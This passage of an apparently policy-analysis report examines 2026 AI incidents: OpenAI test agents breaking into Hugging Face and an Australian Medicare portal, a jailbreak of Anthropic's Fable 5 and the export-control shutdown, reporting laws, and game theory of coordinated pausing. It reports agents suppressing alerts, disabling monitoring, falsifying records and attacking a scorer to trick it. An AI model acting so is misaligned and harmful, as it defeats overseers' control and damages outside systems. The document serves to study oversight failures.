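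In October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Monitoring systems therefore need protection from the agents they monitor.

An alert is also useless if staff let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps work, the activity would be paused within about an hour, whereas the agents spent roughly 58 hours attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI is also developing tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

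Besides pausing the tests, OpenAI temporarily stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. The company chose all of these pauses itself, and no authority had to confirm that it was safe to resume.

### The limits of the outside investigation

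Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to help read the material.

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

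But the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which ended six days before the company's own alert. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, excluding the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

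OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the redactions were not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Investigators who rely on developers to invite them in after future incidents have a reason to soften their reports, and METR says it worried during the work that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents. It stands by its findings but says this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

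Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that authorities should have investigative powers for serious AI incidents, because nobody can list in advance every detail that investigators will need. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model, since it can demand evidence after an air crash without an invitation from the airline. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for people to speak openly.

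An AI investigator would need similar access to logs, staff and the model itself, and the power to choose its own questions. It would also need technical experts and a lot of computing power, because a legal right to see transcripts would be of little use to an agency that couldn't analyse them. METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI models with worse judgement than its own staff.

### California's lawsuit

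California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September, 71 days after it had confirmed its role. The state sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

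If these figures are right, the public had heard about roughly a third of the cases. This is good evidence that investigators with legal powers learn things that voluntary disclosure leaves out. However, some of the incidents may be very minor, since the count depends heavily on how "lost control" is defined.

The attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its conduct, give up the profits from that conduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

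The case may establish facts that OpenAI left out, but it began four months after the attack. It could also make other companies more careful about what they write down.

### What the reporting laws require

California's transparency law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model (text of the law, Counsel Stack).

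The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The California Assembly's analysis describes such risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
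4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The July attack injured nobody and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of that category's conditions, but they did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents worked on falsifying their own records, which makes the case for deception much stronger, although OpenAI says the deception was mostly aimed at the automated grader. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the deception was arguably outside the purpose of the test. The remaining condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to show.

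According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and METR published their findings 16 days later. The timing shows a basic problem with the definition, because officials may need a detailed investigation to decide whether a company must give them a short statement.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July. An Illinois law, SB 315, also uses this definition.

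The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader. It helps developers comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the code, the first report is due within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

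The developer must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI confirmed its role in the attack.

The European rules count a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody dies, so the July attack fits them better than the American ones. The main uncertainty is whether they cover an internal research model that OpenAI never put on the market. The case for covering GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, is stronger because it was on sale, although the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

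*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system, modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. Before deploying a frontier AI system, a company would have to argue that the AI system does not threaten national security. The company would notify a government agency of any incident within 24 hours, and the agency would then help change the company's safety procedures. That help goes well beyond California's law, under which the state reviews the report and may pass it on. But the proposal covers incidents after deployment, so it could also miss an attack by an internal model.

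| Rule | Deadline for a case like July's | Latest date if the clock started on 20 July | Does it cover the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | A state official said no |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | Not in force, and has the same definition |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, less clearly for the internal model |
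| National-security proposal | 24 hours | 21 July | Unclear, because it was written for deployed systems |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, within even the shortest of these deadlines. A shorter deadline would have made almost no difference, because each deadline is counted from when the company knows what has happened. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time, and one that never notices an incident does not have to report it.

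A broader definition would have helped more. Suppose the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever an agent gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI's internal team saw this happen around 26 May, so the report would have been due by 29 May, six weeks before the break-in. Officials might have ignored the report, but they could at least have asked what OpenAI was doing about the incident.

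In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and those did not trigger the law either. One company's openness may have encouraged the others, but it's a poor system if officials learn about several escapes only because one victim noticed a break-in and made it public.

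### A breach in another country

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The delay was between nine and 17 weeks. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

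On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was finding a small number of cases in which models used exposed credentials on other services, and would notify the owners directly. Australia heard nothing for at least another month. Either OpenAI had not yet discovered the Medicare breach, which would be another failure of detection, or it had, and was deciding alone when to tell a foreign government about an intrusion into a public health system.

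California's law would not have solved this problem, because it allows the state to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government but does not mention other countries. Arnold and Llerena explain that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Someone would still have to send the first report to Europe and then decide that Australia needed to see it.

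Under a simpler rule, the developer would notify its own government, the owner of the affected system, and the cybersecurity agency of the country where the system operates, all at the same time. Australia could then have started checking its records without waiting for an American agency to assess the report. The developer may not know at first which country is affected, but it could send a short notice as soon as it found out and add details later.

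### Why companies hesitate, and how to make reporting safer

A company that reports an incident gives regulators, journalists and opposing lawyers information to use against it, while they may never notice a company that stays quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, more open companies will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A report can also reveal trade secrets or unrepaired security flaws.

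The incentives can even discourage a company from looking for risks. If only a risk assessment can create a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company can avoid the duty by doing fewer assessments or doing them badly. A reporting law therefore works better if it also requires monitoring.

Microsoft proposes protected sharing of near misses, which would reduce these drawbacks. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and others report dangerous mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

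An AI version could work similarly. If an agent escaped its test environment, the company would report it promptly, even if the agent had done no harm. A body separate from the regulator would remove the company's name and secrets from the report, then warn other developers and likely targets. Officials could not use the report itself to punish the company, but they could act on evidence they found independently.

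Such a warning might have been useful in May. METR notes that agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards, so other developers would have had good reason to check their own systems. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents also used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, and does not say in its report when it learned of the activity. But the agents used exposed credentials to get in again in July, and a warning in May would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks to look for such credentials.

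California's confidential reports are much less useful for this purpose. The state will publish anonymised summaries of them once a year, starting no earlier than January 2027. A company whose servers are vulnerable needs to hear within days, though annual summaries may be enough for legislators studying trends.

The main objection to protection is that it could shield negligent companies. A company might report every escape to gain immunity and then continue the same unsafe tests. The protection should therefore cover only the report and exclude incidents that harm outsiders. The July attack would not have qualified because it harmed Hugging Face, but the escapes in May and June might have. Companies should also lose the protection if they keep reporting the same failure without fixing it.

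The number of reports could also be a problem. If one company really had more than 80 incidents in its tests, an agency receiving reports from the whole industry could easily miss the important ones. It would need people who could recognise that an improvised message board in May was more worrying than it looked. OpenAI's own incident leaders had not recognised this by early July.

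## Can a government stop a model quickly and well?

OpenAI decided for itself when to shut down its agents in July. A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, the first time it had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The forced withdrawal is the best evidence so far of how quickly officials can stop a model and how good their reasons are likely to be.

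### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with extra filters to block dangerous hacking requests. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

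Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to point out security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

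On Friday, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company replied that the weakness was minor and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 pm Eastern, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Amodei called Lutnick and said this meant the models couldn't remain available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. By about 10 pm, users had lost access.

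### The reported 90-minute deadline

Axios, citing an Anthropic source, reported on 13 June that the government had phoned Anthropic at 1 pm on the Friday and given it 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave similar accounts, also from sources close to the company, though in the Fox Business account the request covered only Fable 5. All three outlets may have spoken to the same person, and none cites a document.

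One official described a longer effort, telling Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only when that failed. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats this account. Both this account and the 90-minute deadline could be true. A deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived, so the 90 minutes probably applied to a demand made by phone and not to the legal order, which took effect immediately.

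### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used export controls, which limit what American companies may send abroad. His order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to send such letters. They need no public consultation, and the department has often used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

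Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign users in San Francisco as well as London, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not US permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people register for such services with an email address and can easily disguise their location. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order, so Anthropic cut off everyone's access.

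Using a model may not count as exporting it. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

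The government has two plausible replies. A foreign company could train its own model on Fable 5's answers, so access might give away some of the technology. Some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology themselves. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority plausible, though he wrote before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

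### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency said its changes weren't good enough, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic made further fixes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

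On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, roughly the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The known terms come mostly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes a new filter and several promises:

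- The filter blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.
- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the government gets early access to both the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
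- It will provide staff and compute for government testing and joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

The government has ways to press companies to keep these voluntary promises. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved users (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know there are "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process (S&P Global, 2026).

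### Was there a real danger?

The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from using one of the world's best hacking tools, and if one technique could get past them, others might too. David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not given anyone access to the dangerous abilities. It had eight other models attempt the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including some of its own older models, two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same result as Fable 5. Anthropic also said the technique had only made the model do routine defensive work, which its filters blocked as an extra precaution.

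Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report and broadly agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used software with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that turning the answers into working scripts took several manual steps. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she had the relevant expertise and gave specific reasons. More than 100 other cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the controls, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), though most had not seen the report.

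This evidence doesn't completely settle the matter, because a technique that first produced a harmless result could still produce harmful ones. thezvi, who considers the order absurd, suggests a fair test. Researchers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos 5 could exploit but weaker models could not, then see whether the technique let Fable 5 exploit it. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but gave no results.

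Evidence from Britain was more worrying. On the day of the release, the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team said the team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The team had obtained malicious answers within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It is unclear whether this influenced the order. The American officials may have been right to doubt the safeguards but chosen a poor example as proof.

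Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would probably score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The British work might score higher on the second, but would lose points on the third if it needed expert effort and many attempts. A scale like this could have helped officials see the difference between the two, though a government should be careful about using one written mainly by the companies it is judging.

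### Was the order political?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, which followed a dispute about how the Pentagon could use its models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) takes its title from an administration official's complaint about Anthropic, and quotes another source who suggested the solution might simply be an "attitude fix".

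Sacks and a White House official denied any link to the earlier disputes, but people would deny a link whether or not there was one. The government's actions are better evidence that there wasn't. The White House had been repairing its relationship with Anthropic that spring, and officials asked the company to withdraw the model before ordering it to. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little reason to harm it. The government soon delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, although OpenAI was on much better terms with the president. The government also lifted the controls in less than three weeks, when keeping them could have done Anthropic far more damage.

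Security officials were also concerned about who had access to Mythos. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. The company later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut that firm off when asked, according to a source close to the company. But the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

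Most likely, a genuine security concern started the episode and bad relations made the response harsher. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell what the motive was, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### How well officials used their power

The government acted quickly. Both models were offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and less than five hours after the letter arrived. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted more than twice as long. However, the officials' task was easier because Amazon had done the detection, they knew exactly whom to call, and Anthropic obeyed the order.

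The response could have been even faster if Anthropic had agreed to the first request. thezvi argues that the company should have taken Fable 5 down and then disputed the reasons, even though he thinks those reasons were nonsense. Complying first and disputing later would be a good rule for emergencies, since a wrongly withdrawn model can come back in a day or two. But companies will follow the rule only if they trust officials to restore a model promptly after a false alarm. After the June order, it took 19 days to restore general access.

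The order was also much broader than the problem. The alleged weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected organisations. If the government distrusted some of those organisations, it could have removed them from the list. On 26 June it restored Mythos 5 to approved users while Fable 5 stayed offline, so a narrower order was possible. Issuing that narrower order two weeks earlier might have achieved most of the same protection.

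Even Anthropic's foreign employees were barred from the models until then. Rozenshtein had warned that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government explained the restrictions badly. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for them, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and officials then gave reporters several. Some pointed to the jailbreak and others to Anthropic's attitude. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concerns about Chinese access. An official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Each reason requires a different remedy. For example, a better filter would fix a jailbreak but would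 not protect government computers from a different model.

Kessler told Congress that agencies outside the Commerce Department had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. He denied that it was "based on a phone call" and said the department had evaluated the risks, but that work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, not his own bureau. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness was the reason for the order.

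The courts provided no quick check either. The order applied "until further notice", so officials never had to justify extending it. Anthropic might well have won a lawsuit, thezvi argues, but suing would have ended most of its hopes of a settlement. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, another reason to avoid a long fight. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

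The order had considerable side effects. Security teams lost a tool they used to find and fix flaws. British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption, and the administration refused. A week before the order, the administration had published a memorandum saying that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American national security depends on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic do this to America's allies. Some businesses responded by signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States, according to a security expert quoted by thezvi. If many do so, a future American order will affect fewer users worldwide.

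### What such an order can reach

The June order shows that a government can stop a hosted model, one that people use over the internet while the weights stay on servers the developer controls or rents. Anthropic and its cloud partners could end everyone's access without having to find the users. The order also worked worldwide because it bound an American company. Britain could not have done the same, nor could it undo the shutdown.

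None of this would work against stolen or published weights, which can be run without the developer. Kimi K2.7 had already reproduced the demonstration that worried officials, and officials had no way to switch that model off. Moussouris expects many open-weight and foreign models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

The order would also be a poor way to stop a model that a company uses only internally. It barred foreign employees from using both models, but American employees could legally have kept using them for research, and Anthropic did not have to delete or isolate the weights. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would have allowed its American staff to keep running the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Officials would have needed to know about those tests first. In June, they learned of the problem only because an outside company had access to the model.

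## Can competing companies slow down together?

The June order took two of Anthropic's models offline but left its rivals free to continue. Slowing frontier AI development as a whole would require several companies to hold back at once, although each could gain by quietly continuing. Axios describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory example in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

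### The incentive to race

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below cover everything a company cares about, including its profits and the risk of a disaster. A's score comes first in each pair.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A scores 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by slowing. This can happen even if both companies believe racing is dangerous.

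Public appeals don't change these scores. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking every laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

### How soon someone must notice cheating

Companies face this choice again and again, so each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose they agree to slow down. If one secretly races, the other notices after k periods, and both race from then on.

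Let d be the weight a company gives to the next period compared with the current one. If d is 0.9, a score of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 today. A company has a lower d if it is impatient or doubts the agreement will last.

A company that keeps slowing down scores 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A cheat scores 5 for k periods and 1 afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or:

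d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With d at 0.9, six periods give 0.53 and seven give 0.48, so the other company must notice within six periods. The limit depends heavily on patience:

| Weight on the next period (d) | Latest period in which detection still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 |
| Below 0.5 | Cheating always pays |

If each period is a month, METR's 16-week review of Anthropic's July models would be fast enough at 0.9 but too slow at 0.8. METR also had Anthropic's cooperation, whereas a company that was cheating would try to hide the evidence.

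The companies may become less patient when they most need to be patient. If executives come to believe that the next few months will decide the race, they will care less about what happens afterwards, and d will fall.

### What would make cooperation harder

The model assumes two identical companies whose scores never change. Cheating is always detected, and there are no false alarms. Neither company knows when the game will end. If they knew, they would race in the final period, and expecting that, they would also race in the period before it, and so on back to the start. The punishment is permanent. Real companies would probably want a way to resume cooperation after a misunderstanding, but a milder punishment deters less, so they would need to notice cheating sooner.

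The model's most important assumption is that both companies prefer slowing together to racing together. A company that thinks the danger is small may not, and better monitoring wouldn't change that. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position is also worth more to the leader than to its followers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace.

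Adding companies makes cooperation harder. Suppose a third company refuses to join, and its racing lowers the value of a joint slowdown from 3 to 2 for the other two. The condition becomes d^k ≥ (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. With d = 0.9, they have two periods to notice cheating instead of six. Even if everyone joins, there are more companies to watch, and the least patient one may be the first to break the agreement.

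A large prize for getting ahead has a similar effect. If racing alone scored 21 instead of 5, the condition would be d^k ≥ 0.9. At a weight of 0.9, cooperation could then hold only if the rival noticed cheating within one period. With any larger prize, cheating would pay even if the rival noticed that quickly.

The worst case is that one company cheats and gains a permanent lead, for example because its AI improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. The other company then cannot punish the cheating. Monitoring can still help, but only if it reveals the cheating before the lead becomes decisive.

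### A scheme for pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and does not publish the related research.
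3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step directly addresses the incentive to race, because a company that admits to a problem no longer falls behind while fixing it. However, one failed test could stop much of the industry, so companies would have a shared interest in easy tests. They would also argue about which models are similar enough to the failed one that they should be paused too.

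Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Felstead assesses the risk that each would break American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower than for a joint contract, but still real |
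| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI now have part of the mutual-auditor version, since both have agreements with METR. But neither has publicly promised to pause if METR finds a dangerous capability in the other's model.

Anthropic came closer to such a promise in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This strategy is sensible in the model because the company cooperates only as long as its rivals do. But Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and no such terms exist yet.

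### What the companies said in September 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had already paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after the July attack.

In his essay published on 12 September, Amodei set out a three-step plan but committed Anthropic to only one step, embedded evaluators. He said that shared limits on the rate of progress would need industry-wide coordination and, for some measures, government support.

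According to Berkowitz's timeline of the replies, Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose AI division is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." At 12:30 pm Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Neither Musk nor Hassabis made a specific commitment in the replies Berkowitz quotes.

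The companies were also talking privately. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### What has changed since

| Company | Commitment on 12 September | Known conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators at work, a delay in training its next model, and a short wait before using new models for some research |
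| OpenAI | The same | Agreements with four evaluators, and a further pause in training |
| SpaceXAI | None specified | No reported slowdown |
| Google DeepMind | None specified | No reported slowdown |

The evaluators are the clearest result of the September exchange, because OpenAI publicly matched a rival's commitment and then acted on it. In the model, evaluators shorten k, the time it takes to notice cheating, but they don't lower what a company gains by racing alone.

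Anthropic's delay is a more direct form of pacing because it affects a model's development as well as its release date. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, a six-week delay would take up nearly half of that lead.

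Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a much smaller sacrifice. According to the wording Häggström quotes, it applies only to research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so the company could use a new model for safety research immediately.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped a secure test environment, according to a headline on the page of Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is evidence that the company will interrupt valuable work after a failure. But OpenAI was responding to its own incident, as it had in the summer, and doesn't appear to have been responding to a rival's restraint.

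Other developments have so far been mostly talk. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has walked employees through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, but OpenAI will probably find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. On 30 November he called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. He also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

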